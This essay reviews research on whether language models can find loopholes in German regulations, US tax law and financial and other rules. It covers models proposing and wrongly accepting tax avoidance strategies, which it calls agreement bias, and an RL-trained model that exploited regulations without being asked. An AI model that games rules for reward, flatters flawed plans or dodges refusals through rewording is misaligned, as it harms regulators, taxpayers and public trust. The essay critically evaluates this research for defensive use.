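### Missing citations in German regulations

Ringe and Folkerts published their findings on 28 October 2026. They searched for a kind of flaw that German constitutional law makes unusually easy to define.

Parliaments often lack the time or expertise to settle every detail in a statute, so they authorize the government to fill in the rest by regulation. In Germany, Article 80(1) of the constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provisions that authorize it (its legal basis), which helps keep the government within the powers parliament gave it. Any part of a regulation that the cited provisions do not cover is void.

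A town council could impose the same requirement on its library. Suppose rule 5 lets the librarian set fines, rule 6 lets her set opening hours, and she puts up a notice changing both "under rule 5". The new fines are valid, but the new opening hours are void because she did not cite rule 6, even though it gave her the power to set them.

Ringe and Folkerts give three examples of regulations that they believe contain void provisions. One is the regulation on occupational diseases, which the government amended in July 2026. The amendment makes a medical advisory council's working papers confidential. It cites the subsection of the social code that lets the government designate diseases as occupational, but not the next subsection, which contains the power to regulate the council. If Ringe and Folkerts are right, the confidentiality rule has no legal force.

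This is a gap in the usual sense, because the government meant to keep the papers confidential and may have failed. But it would not count as a legal zero-day, because few people outside the field would notice if the papers became public, and the government could presumably reissue the rule with the right citation.

A court would have to decide whether the rule is void. Ringe and Folkerts introduce their examples as void provisions, but in their summary of this one they write more cautiously that the rule "may be void". The subsection that the government failed to cite requires it to regulate the council "in the regulation under subsection 1", and the government did cite subsection 1. A government lawyer could therefore argue that both subsections concern a single regulation and that the citation was sufficient. The amendment took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time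 to test the point in court.

The Australian cases show that predicting the outcome of such arguments is risky. Senator Matthew Canavan appeared to have been an Italian citizen since birth, because a 1983 Italian court decision let mothers pass on their citizenship. The High Court was not satisfied that he was an Italian citizen, preferring a reading of Italian law that required him to take a further step. Twomey calls his survival as a senator "the great oddity of this case". She also notes that the Court followed precedent closely in the citizenship cases but overturned it in another section 44 case the same year. She concludes that the weight the Court gives to precedent and to a provision's purpose is unpredictable.

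### How much the German findings show about ability

Searching for missing citations demands less of a model than searching for many other kinds of gaps. The model must work out which power a provision depends on, which takes real legal reading, and then check whether the regulation cites that power. It does not have to guess what the rule makers wanted or imagine how somebody might behave. Success is therefore good evidence that models can find formal defects, but weaker evidence that they can find loopholes like the one in the coin program, where every individual rule was valid.

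Ringe and Folkerts report "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" and identify their tools only as large language models (LLMs). They don't say how many candidates the models proposed or how many survived checking, so nobody can work out the precision of the search. If twenty flaws held up out of thirty candidates, a junior lawyer at a ministry could do the checking in a week, but if the models had proposed three thousand, the people who sorted through them would deserve most of the credit. Without the models' names, nobody can repeat the search or tell whether a later model does better.

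Recall cannot be measured because no one knows how many German regulations have this defect. Even a complete list of confirmed findings would not show how many the models missed.

Ringe and Folkerts published only flaws that they judged would not cause serious harm if exploited. This seems right, because a legislature cannot send out a fix overnight as a software company can, and anyone who reads about a flaw could try to exploit it. But readers cannot tell from the published examples whether the unpublished findings are more serious, equally minor or wrong. Independent lawyers could examine the full list in confidence and report how many findings they accept, which would settle much of this without making any dangerous flaw public.

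Sadler and Sherburn faced a milder version of the same problem. They planted flaws partly to avoid the ethical trouble of testing models on real ones. They also withheld the instructions they gave the models, so that the text would not affect future results.

The German findings have drawn little public reaction so far. Schneier linked to them on 3 November, calling the work "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming". German lawyers do not seem to have replied in print. They would be better able than Schneier to judge whether the citations are defective, since that depends on how German courts apply Article 80.

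### Reading the two studies together

Models found almost nothing in the 2025 study and real flaws in the 2026 one, but the two studies can't be used to measure progress. They used different laws and looked for different kinds of flaw. More importantly, Sadler and Sherburn counted every failure, while Ringe and Folkerts selected examples from their successes. Progress of that kind is still likely, given how much models have improved elsewhere.

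A model that solves few of the puzzles can still find many real flaws. If 2,000 of a country's regulations each had a hidden defect and a model noticed 5% of the defects, it would find 100. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit might need only one, but a government that wants to repair its laws also has to worry about the 1,900 the model missed.

Diakopoulos urges governments to run language models over existing laws and new drafts so they can fix the flaws first. This would be close to the task Sadler and Sherburn gave their models. Whether it is practical depends largely on how many false alarms the models raise, because a lawyer has to read every reported flaw and decide whether a court would agree. Ringe and Folkerts are best placed to supply a first estimate of the false-alarm rate, if they kept a record of the candidates they rejected.

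## Tax law: generating and checking avoidance strategies

In tax law, researchers have measured how often a model's proposed exploits work and how often a model accepts one that does not. The German findings include neither measure. Tax suits this kind of test because every strategy has the same aim, to reduce the tax owed. Models from 2024 sometimes devised workable strategies, but models from 2025 were still poor at telling good strategies from bad ones.

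### The Shelter Check proposal

In *Peracchi* (1998), an American appeals court ruled for the taxpayer and ended its opinion with two paragraphs on whether the decision would make new tax shelters possible, covering only a few scenarios. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would do this check thoroughly. A judge's clerk could upload a draft opinion, or a congressional aide a draft bill, and the program would look for ways to combine the new text with existing law to reduce somebody's tax. The IRS, the American tax authority, could also use the program to find shelters in existing law and close them.

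No person could do this search by hand. The tax code has about 1.7 million words and the regulations 11.4 million, and courts have decided more than 51,000 federal tax cases. Many strategies combine two or more of these sources, which tax lawyers call authorities. If there are 100,000 authorities, checking a new one against each of them means checking 100,000 pairs, but checking the existing ones against each other means checking almost 5 billion. Large accounting firms can afford that larger search more easily than the IRS or a university can. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore wanted taxpayers to report to the IRS any strategy found with AI tools that the general public cannot use.

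They also argued that the software should favor recall over precision, missing as few strategies as possible even if it raises many false alarms, because human tax lawyers are good at judging a strategy once they see it but bad at foreseeing it. Whether this is sensible depends on how many false alarms there are and how much work it takes to review them. The team's later experiments give some idea of both.

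Those experiments appear in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), which puts the cost of tax-minimization schemes to the US government at over $600 billion a year. This is probably much too high, because the figure comes from the IRS's projections of the whole tax gap, which includes ordinary evasion. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) cites official estimates that put the 2006 gap at $450 billion and attribute $91 billion of it to shelters built from partnerships, trusts and similar entities.

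### Thirty-six past strategies

The experiments use 36 past American tax avoidance strategies. Twenty-nine come from the IRS's public register of "listed transactions", which taxpayers must report if they use them. Four come from court cases, two from well-known flaws in the 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. The public descriptions leave out details a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer had to reconstruct the strategies, which took at least nine hours each. Many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the set would have cost at least $324,000, which explains why it is so small.

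Each strategy comes with extracts from the relevant law, the background facts, the goals, the steps, and a legal analysis of why those steps arguably achieve the goals. It also comes with a sabotaged version of one step, which makes the strategy certain to fail if it replaces the original.

To avoid library fines, Ben returns the novel on the last day of the loan and borrows it again. A sabotaged version of this trick would have him return it on day 23, so that he owes a dollar.

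Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a strategy *viable* if there is a reasonable legal argument for it, even one that might lose, and *correct* if it would survive a challenge in court. Under American rules, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy that has a "reasonable basis" may avoid penalties if it fails. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope to avoid an audit. Ben's plan is viable because neither of the library's two rules forbids it, but whether it is correct depends on who would hear the library's complaint.

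Some avoidance strategies are legally valid. In *Summa Holdings*, the IRS challenged a combination of two tax breaks that Congress had enacted more than twenty years apart. The court allowed the combination because Congress had explicitly enacted both. The IRS cannot stop such a strategy in court, so stopping it requires a change in the law.

### Telling broken strategies from working ones

The team tested OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Meta's older Llama 3.3 as a baseline. In one task, the models judged each of the 193 steps in the lawyer's analyses. In another, they read the law, the facts and the strategy, but not the lawyer's analysis, and judged whether the strategy met its goals. They then did the same for the sabotaged versions.

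| Model | Analysis steps judged viable (of 193) | Real strategies judged viable (of 36) | Real strategies judged correct (of 36) | Sabotaged strategies judged viable (of 36) | Sabotaged strategies judged correct (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 193 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 193 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 185 | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 192 | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

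The nearly perfect scores in the first column are less informative than they look. They are partly a result of editing, because the team showed its analyses to the three newer models and revised them to meet every legally valid objection. Gemini's remaining objections included simple mistakes, such as overlooking the rule that dividends from a wholly owned American subsidiary to its American parent are tax-free.

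The zeros in the last column also result from the method, because the team kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until none of the three newer models judged any of the altered strategies correct. The team gives no expert count of how many of the real strategies are correct. Some would presumably fail in court, so Gemini's 31 could be a worse result than Claude's 22.

The most useful column shows how many sabotaged strategies each model judged viable. A tax expert would accept none of them, but the three newer models accepted between 12 and 20. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call this *agreement bias*, a tendency to say that a plan works when it does not. The models often made up facts that would make the strategy work. For example, a model with this bias might read that Ben returned the novel on day 23 and assume that the library had been closed for two days.

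The team rewrote the sabotaged steps to rule out such assumptions. It did not look at the viability answers while rewriting, but the changes probably lowered those numbers too. The models might have accepted more of the lawyer's first drafts.

Claude's judgments also seemed easy to sway with a legal argument. When the prompt included the lawyer's analysis, the number of real strategies Claude judged correct rose from 22 to 33, although the law and the facts were the same. The number rose from 26 to 29 for o3 and fell from 31 to 27 for Gemini. Claude's apparent susceptibility is worrying in a checker, because people who sell tax strategies usually supply a legal argument for them.

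### What false alarms would cost

Suppose a tax agency has 1,000 candidate strategies and 50 of them, or 5%, would work. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. A checker as accurate as o3 would accept 35 out of every 36 working strategies, or about 49 of the 50. It would also accept 12 out of every 36 bad ones, or about 317 of the 950. The share of accepted strategies that work would then be

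(0.05 × 35/36) / (0.05 × 35/36 + 0.95 × 12/36) ≈ 13%.

At Claude's rate of 20 in 36, the checker would accept about 528 bad strategies, and about 8% of all the strategies it accepted would work.

Even so, the first checker would save a good deal of labor, because it would cut the strategies to review from 1,000 to about 366 and lose only one or two that work. But the agency's lawyers would still spend most of their time on strategies that fail. For half of the accepted strategies to work, the checker could accept only about 5% of the bad ones, or fewer than two of the 36 bad strategies in the test.

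The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of candidates work. About 31% of the strategies that the best model wrote itself worked. If 31% of the candidates worked too, 56% of those the first checker accepted would work. In a blind search through pairs of authorities, a far smaller share of candidates would work. If each of the 100,000 pairings for one draft ruling produced a candidate, and the checker accepted a third of the bad ones, the IRS would get about 33,000 false alarms. With a checker like this, it is hard to defend favoring recall over precision.

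Each sabotaged strategy differs from a real one by a single step, so it should be harder to reject than most bad ideas. A search that produced many obviously bad candidates might therefore have a lower false-alarm rate than this test did.

### Filling in a step and inventing a whole strategy

The team also removed one step at a time from the known strategies and asked the models to supply the missing step. This produced 144 questions, and o3 graded each answer from 0 to 3. The best model got full marks on slightly more than half the questions.

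These scores may understate the models' ability, because an answer that differed in meaning from the original step would lose points even if it also worked. The grading looks fairly reliable, though the evidence is indirect. The team found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a human expert's grades and those of o1, an earlier OpenAI model (1 would mean identical rankings), but it then used o3 to grade the test, including o3's own answers.

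In the hardest task, the models had to invent a complete strategy from the law, the background facts and the goals. The team ran this test on OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Each wrote 36 strategies, and a tax expert graded them. A strategy got the full 3 points if it worked under the law supplied, met its goals and made basic commercial sense, even if it was nothing like the original.

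o1-preview got full marks on 11 strategies and Claude 3.5 on 7. Their average grades were 1.47 and 1.23. A difference of four strategies out of 36 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that o1-preview was better. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the models overall as "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance".

The prompts made the task much easier by supplying the authorities behind a strategy that already existed, cut down to the relevant passages. A model that got full marks showed that it could assemble a strategy from the right materials, but not that it could find those materials among 13 million words of code and regulations. On the other hand, each model wrote only one strategy per prompt, and repeated attempts would probably have produced more that worked.

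The newer models were poor graders of whole strategies, so picking out the good ones would have been difficult. The rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude never gave a 0 and graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did.

### The apparently novel strategy

One of o1-preview's 11 top-graded strategies seems new. The team searched court decisions, IRS documents and other publications for anything that suggested it and found nothing. It also concluded that the strategy differs substantially from the closest known one. The model's training data might have included private tax-planning documents, but the team considers this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely.

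For the same reason, the search could not show that no adviser had ever thought of the strategy, though it is good evidence that the strategy was not publicly known. The research team judged both quality and novelty.

Despite the full marks, the same researchers wrote in a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, that the strategy is "probably a loser in court" and that a taxpayer who used it would likely have to report it to the IRS. They saw little danger to the Treasury but called the result a wake-up call.

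A top grade in this test therefore means something closer to "viable" than to "correct". The expert asked whether a strategy worked under the authorities in the prompt, but a court would also apply the rest of the law. Nobody has reported how many of the other 17 top-graded strategies would survive a challenge, so the share of correct ones could be well below 11 in 36. A strategy that would lose in court can still make money if the IRS never examines it.

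The team published its code and five of the 36 past strategies. It withheld the other 31 to keep them out of future models' training data and away from researchers who want to help taxpayers avoid tax. It shared all 36 with researchers at the IRS, and offers them to others who work against tax avoidance and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. This seems a reasonable compromise, because most of the withheld strategies are already on an IRS list, but the list lacks the instructions that nine hours of work on each strategy produced.

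### How old these results are

Blair-Stanek and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. The models in the generation test were about a year and a half old or more by then and are now more than two years old. The models in the checking tests are about a year newer. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of either test on current models, which would probably do considerably better.

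The closest recent study concerns ordinary tax calculations. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on tax cases with a contradiction added. In one case, a married couple files jointly in one sentence and separately in another. GPT-5 mini ignored the conflict and gave the same answer, $6,621, as it had without the contradiction. The four models that were best at normal cases gave their original answer to 63–76% of the contradictory ones, even though the instructions let them decline to answer. When asked instead whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

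So a model may fail to mention a problem that it can detect when asked. This might apply to agreement bias too. The tax team asked only whether each strategy was viable or correct, and asking for the step that breaks the strategy might have exposed more of the sabotage. But a flaw in a tax plan is much harder to notice than two sentences that contradict each other, so the improvement could be smaller.

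### Searching rules translated into logic

A different approach replaces the model's judgment with an exact search. It translates the rules into formal logic, often in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. A program then tries many sequences of permitted actions and calculates the tax after each one.

For the town library, the programmer would enter the 21-day limit, the 50-cent fine and two actions, borrowing and returning. The program would soon find Ben's trick. It would not assume that the library had closed for two days, because it can only use the facts it has.

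Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built such a system for a multinational company that owns a patent. They translated a small selection of corporate and tax rules and gave the company three kinds of action: creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent and transferring it. They fixed the company's revenue in each of four countries, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda served as a tax haven.

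Every complete plan was for the same business, so in an ideal tax system the company's after-tax profit would have been about the same under each. When the researchers ranked the plans by profit, they found sharp drops between groups, which suggested that each group used a different tax structure. They then identified the legal provisions that plans in the most profitable group relied on unusually often.

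The counts were enough to identify the Dutch half of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, the scheme Schneier used as his main example, but not the Irish half. A second program, which learned rules describing the structure of the most profitable plans, recovered the essentials of the whole scheme.

Those learned rules had a precision of 0.83. The paper lists their sensitivity (recall) as 0.994 and their specificity as 0.67, but its combined score of 0.743 fits a recall of 0.67. The two labels are probably swapped, in which case the rules missed about a third of the most profitable plans.

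The researchers chose a famous scheme in advance and translated the laws it depends on. Their result shows that a search can recover a loophole from rules that contain it, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would find an unknown loophole in a whole tax code.

Hemberg and colleagues, at MIT and the research organization MITRE, had earlier set tax planners and auditors against each other in a simulation. They coded American partnership tax rules by hand. One population of programs contained tax schemes, the other contained audit checklists, and both evolved over many rounds. A scheme's score was

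d × (1 − s),

where d is the deductible loss that the scheme creates and s is its risk of an audit. The auditors' score was the negative of this. A scheme that creates a loss of $100,000 with a 20% audit risk scores 80,000, and one that creates a loss of $150,000 with a 60% risk scores only 60,000. As the auditors learned to recognize one kind of scheme, the planners moved to another, and the two sides went back and forth. The IRS has had the same experience. After it changed its audits to detect a shelter called BOSS, a variant known as "Son of BOSS" got past them.

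Bhattacharya's MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2025), used language models for both roles. The planner consistently found the same known partnership scheme as in the 2016 study, along with variants more effective than the known versions. Effectiveness here presumably means the simulation's own measure, which covers tax saved and suspicion avoided, so a tax lawyer would still have to check the variants. Rewarding schemes for avoiding suspicion may also favor hard-to-detect illegal schemes over more visible lawful ones.

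The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues for the logical approach in *Posting Through the Singularity*, a November article in Lawfare (Shapiro, 2026). He holds that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them do. He compares these machines to model checkers, tools that use mathematical logic to verify software. Device drivers had been crashing Windows, and Microsoft began using a model checker to catch their bugs before the drivers shipped.

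The comparison with software works well for deriving consequences from rules, but less well for recognizing a loophole. Everyone agrees that a device driver should not crash the computer, whereas a legislature rarely lists the results it wants to prevent, so a program that searches a statute needs a substitute for that list. Fratrič and colleagues used the principle that the same business should bear about the same tax. This principle is sensible, but it would also flag every tax break that a legislature intended.

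According to *Scott Shapiro Interview*, a set of course notes for lawyers, Shapiro's company translates rules on employee benefits into logic, so he has a commercial interest in the method. Even so, he warns that it suits detailed regulations but not questions such as negligence or undue influence, which have no neat set of conditions.

### What translation costs and what it loses

Lawsky (2024) explains in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* that the computer-readable version of the American tax code only labels the parts of the text. A computer cannot calculate with the law until someone translates the meaning of each rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues judged in 2022 that doing this by hand for all tax authorities would be prohibitively expensive.

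Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested how much of the work a model can take over. They used nine sections of the tax code that experts had translated into Prolog by hand, and 100 cases that require calculating how much tax someone owes. They ran GPT-5 on the cases in three ways.

| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
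|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax directly from the text | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translated the rules and the facts into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the facts, with hand-translated rules and similar cases supplied | 86 | 9 | 5 |

GPT-5 did best with the human translation. When it translated the rules itself, it got fewer cases right than when it read the text directly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers, because a faulty program often fails to run. In contrast, o3 got more cases right with its own translation (75) than by reading the text (56). Automatic translation was therefore useful in 2025, but not dependable enough for a search that might use the same faulty rule thousands of times. Fratrič and colleagues also found that translation was their main bottleneck.

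Translating tax law into code has the advantage that the program always gives the same result for the same rules, though that result will be wrong every time if the translation is wrong. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recognized a known inconsistency in the tax code with only one of three kinds of prompt, while a Prolog version made the detection deterministic.

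The biggest loss is ambiguity, because editors had reworded the nine sections to be self-contained and unambiguous before anyone translated them. This is fine for calculating an ordinary tax bill, but many avoidance strategies depend on a word that has two defensible readings. Fratrič and colleagues recognize the problem and let users add different interpretations as separate rules, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten provisions with two readings each give 1,024 versions of the law.

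A translator can also remove a gap by accident. Someone who knows what the library wants might write a rule that counts the total days a reader has had a book. That is a natural reading of the rule's purpose, but it blocks Ben's trick, which the actual wording allows. The search would then miss the gap, and the rules would appear sound.

A search can miss a gap that depends on rules the translator left out. Even a perfect translation of the Mint's terms of sale would not have revealed the coin scheme, because the airline miles came from another organization's rules. Omissions can also produce false positives. American courts can disallow a transaction that has no economic substance or business purpose, so a search that leaves out this doctrine will report strategies that would fail.

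The two methods could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a language model could propose strategies and a program could test them against formal versions of the law. Later experiments strengthen the case for this, because the models were better at proposing strategies than at rejecting bad ones. An agency could avoid most of the work of translating the whole code by translating only the few provisions that each proposed strategy relies on. A formal check should catch many sabotaged steps, such as Ben returning his novel two days late, but a lawyer would still have to judge whether a court would accept the strategies that pass.

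## Financial and other regulation: rediscovering loopholes that were later closed

When a regulator amends a rule to close a loophole, the amendment records what the loophole was. An evaluator can give a model the rule as it stood before the amendment, along with a goal to pursue under it, and check whether the model's plans use that loophole. The answer key comes from real events, so the evaluator doesn't need to plant a flaw or pay a tax lawyer to reconstruct an old strategy.

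In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Wei Liu and colleagues at King's College London tested a model on 32 real rule systems. It found about 61% of the loopholes that later amendments closed. They present this mainly as evidence that a model trained to maximize a reward starts to exploit regulations without being asked. But the same model found about 54% without that training, so the study is better evidence of what models can already do than of how the training changes them.

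### The 72 settings

The test, called SocioHack, has 72 settings, each a simplified rule system written as text. The 32 historical settings describe real regulations as they stood before later amendments, on subjects from airline tickets and drug patents to government procurement and the salary cap in American basketball. For the 20 synthetic settings, the researchers wrote one example by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generate more. Each synthetic setting contains one or two of ten general kinds of loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below, and human annotators checked that the intended loophole was there. The 20 fictional settings are the synthetic ones moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the rules and rewards unchanged.

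In every setting, the model reads background, its role and task, the rules in force, and a list of outcomes that earn or lose points. It then writes a plan in prose. It does not see the later amendments or the formulas that determine the outcome of each action.

The town library could be a setting too. Ben would earn a point for each day he has the novel and lose a point for each 50 cents in fines. Suppose the library later required returned books to stay on the shelf for a week. An evaluator would remove that amendment from the rules and keep it as the answer key. If the model plans for Ben to return the novel and immediately borrow it again, it has found the gap that the amendment closed.

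A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the institution. It first identifies which actions from a fixed list the plan involves and what would follow, such as how long Ben has the novel and what he owes. Then it adds up the points.

The model in training was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote six plans in each of ten rounds, and training made it more likely to write plans like the high-scoring ones. When a plan exploited a loophole, Gemini 3 Flash drafted a rule to close it, and later plans had to work under that rule as well.

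### How many old loopholes the model found

SocioHack defines recall as the share of real amendments whose loophole appears in at least one of the model's plans, and precision as the share of the model's reported loopholes that match at least one amendment.

On the historical settings, the trained model had a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%. Liu and colleagues compared it with methods that do not change the model. In plain sampling, the untrained model writes the same number of plans independently. In evolutionary search, a model combines and varies the best plans so far.

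| Method | Recall, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

The precision looks very good compared with the tax experiments, where models accepted many broken strategies, but matching an amendment is an easier standard to meet. A match shows only that a plan targets a gap that once existed, and the plan might not have worked. Each plan can also match any of several amendments, and a broad plan can match many of them. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten amendments in its setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may give too much credit to broad strategies.

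Precision also counts a real but previously unknown loophole as a false positive, because no amendment closed it. A model that only repeated well-known loopholes could therefore score higher than one that found new ones.

### What training added

The percentages for the historical settings are consistent with a total of 320 amendments, or ten per setting, which would mean the trained model found 196 and the untrained model 172. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, and its margin of error would be about 7.6 points if the 320 results were independent. Both models were tested on the same amendments, so a setting-by-setting comparison could narrow that margin. But training clearly accounts for only a small part of the trained model's 61%.

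It did no better than the alternatives on the invented settings. It was about level with evolutionary search on the synthetic set and scored 8.5 points below plain sampling on the fictional set. Liu and colleagues explain that these settings concentrate on planted loopholes, so a method has little left to gain once it has found them. That could explain why training had no advantage, but not why the trained model did worse on the fictional set. Perhaps it settled on one kind of plan too early, while independent attempts stayed varied. With only 20 settings, the gap could also be due to chance.

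Training did better in another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the historical settings and tested it on the invented ones. The best version beat the models trained directly on the invented sets by more than 15 points, which puts it above 67% on the fictional set and ahead of plain sampling. This suggests that the model learned something general about looking for loopholes. However, this version was the best of several saved during training, and the result overstates the benefit if it was picked after seeing the scores.

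Training may also improve plans in ways that recall does not measure. When Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly closed the most common loophole in a shared pool of plans, the trained model's plans survived much longer than those from evolutionary search.

Even the untrained model exploited rules without being asked. It received the same kind of task as the trained model, with a goal and a points list but no request for loopholes, and its plans still used many. This is evidence about models' willingness to exploit rules, which is relevant to Schneier's worry about an AI that hacks a system while pursuing some other goal. But the settings make exploitation tempting. Ben earns points for keeping the novel and none for letting other readers have it, so a person with the same instructions might well choose the same trick.

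ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), an Indian news report based on an article in Science, states that the model kept finding ways around the rules even after more than 100 rounds of patching in some scenarios. In the paper, Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five historical settings. The number of distinct loopholes kept rising, to 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. But scores mostly peaked early, and in four of the five settings no plan from the last round passed the test's check.

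Many of the later finds also seem to be earlier loopholes reworded. Liu and colleagues observe that the new rules often blocked a plan as it was worded but not its underlying mechanism. For example, if the library banned borrowing a book again on the day it was returned, Ben could borrow it again the next morning. Counting this as a second loophole would measure the library's drafting as much as Ben's ingenuity.

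Multiplying the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20 also left recall largely flat, though it delayed the first successful loophole. Presumably a plan that stays within the rules seldom triggers a penalty, so the size of the penalty matters little.

### Discovery or memory

Many of the historical loopholes are famous, and the model had probably read about them. In the drug patent setting, the first new rule matched a reform Congress enacted in 2003. The next rules matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision on payments that delay generic drugs. Later rules resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as the model retracing the history of reform and then going beyond it.

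A simpler explanation is that the models' training data included this history. The unpassed bills are public, and people have debated these practices for years. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the new rules, so their order may partly reflect its training data on American drug law rather than what the trained model found.

The model did no worse on the fictional settings, such as the borrowing rules of an invented academy, than on the synthetic ones. No training data describes these fictional rules, so the model does not need familiar names to find a loophole. But the comparison does not show how much the model relied on memory in the real cases, because the synthetic settings were also invented, having just been generated by GPT-5.1.

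Moving the 32 historical settings into invented worlds would be more informative. If recall then fell from 61% to, say, 30%, memory would probably explain about half of the original result. Researchers could also use only amendments that regulators adopted after the model's training data ends, although fewer would be available.

Whether a model remembered a loophole or worked it out matters less for some purposes than for others. A regulator drafting a new rule would benefit from a model that knows every past loophole and recognizes where it could apply again, but someone looking for a loophole to exploit today gains nothing from one that was closed in 2003.

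According to ThePrint, the model also found new loopholes, which the researchers kept private for safety reasons. No lawyers confirmed them. Gemini 3 Flash rated the plans' feasibility, and Liu and colleagues describe the output as hypotheses that experts must verify. The tax research gives reason for caution, because its one apparently new strategy got full marks from an expert but would probably still lose in court.

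### One model as simulator and judge

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the institutions, scored the plans, wrote the new rules and decided which plans matched which amendments, so an error in how it interprets a regulation can affect every stage. A plan that depends on the error would score highly in the simulation, and the same model might then accept it as a real loophole.

Liu and colleagues checked two of these roles against people. For the judge, they took 100 pairs of a plan and an amendment, half of which the judge had labeled a match. Two annotators labeled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The judge agreed with the final label on 93 pairs. The two annotators agreed with each other less often, 83% of the time, so it is often unclear whether a plan uses the loophole an amendment closed.

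The annotators' instructions include an example from securities law. The plan is to set up a program of share sales just before an earnings announcement, and the amendment forbids people who hold inside information from setting up new programs. The two texts share few words, but they concern the same loophole. In three of its seven errors, the judge wrongly matched plans that did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes, and so counted compliance as exploitation.

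Even rare false matches can inflate recall, because one matching plan is enough to count an amendment as found. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-matching pairs and each amendment were compared with 20 plans, an amendment whose loophole no plan used would still be counted as found about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20, assuming independent errors). The check on 100 pairs cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are in the full data, because the researchers chose half the pairs from the judge's matches. The problem affects every method in the table, so the comparison between training and sampling is more trustworthy than the 61% figure.

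To check the simulator, annotators read 64 plans and judged whether Gemini 3 Flash had recorded the right actions. They approved its record about 90% of the time, but 18 of the plans were easy because they involved none of the listed actions. On the other 46, both annotators approved the record in 74% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had just learned to write plans that the simulator scores highly. They showed the model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and tended to pick whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the loopholes are not just artifacts of how the simulator scores plans. The evidence is weak, because training can lead a model to produce high-scoring plans without enabling it to predict their scores when asked.

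None of these checks shows that the simulated institutions behave like real ones. In the school district case, the board of elections filled in the missing stretch of boundary on its own authority. A simulator will do this only if its instructions or its own judgment allow it. This is less of a concern in the historical settings, because regulators thought those loopholes were real enough to close.

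Jakob Stenseke, an MIT researcher who studies ethical AI systems and who commented on the study for Science, was more alarmed. ThePrint quotes him as saying he was "worried but not surprised" and that, as a policymaker, "I would care about this more than anything right now". The study alone does not justify ranking this problem above all others. None of its plans went to a real agency or company, and its confirmed finds are loopholes that regulators have already dealt with.

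Liu told Science that cost had forced the team to use a relatively weak model, and that stronger ones may discover more loopholes. This is likely, but the study's comparison of models does not show it. After the same training, Qwen models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters had recalls of 51.88% and 51.56% on the historical settings, and a Google Gemma model with 26 billion had 46.88%. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest ones. The lack of improvement with size may also mean that the test rewards broad familiarity with old loopholes, which small models already have.

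Yulan He, one of Liu's co-authors, told Science that governments could use the method to "identify all potential loopholes" before making a regulation, but the trained model missed almost four in ten of the loopholes that regulators already knew about. Nobody knows what share of the unknown ones it would find. The method could still be a useful first check, much like the one Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed for tax law.

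### What a refusal says about ability

When Liu and colleagues also asked the model openly to hack each system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked it to earn as many points as possible under the rules, it almost never refused, even though many of the resulting plans exploited loopholes. The refusals depended on the wording of the request rather than on what the plan would do. The model also refused much more often in the synthetic settings than in their fictional versions, although the loopholes were the same.

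Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to cheat the town library, and the model declines. If the evaluator records this as a failure, the model will appear unable to find Ben's trick. But the same model might suggest the trick if asked to help Ben keep his novel for as long as possible at the lowest cost.

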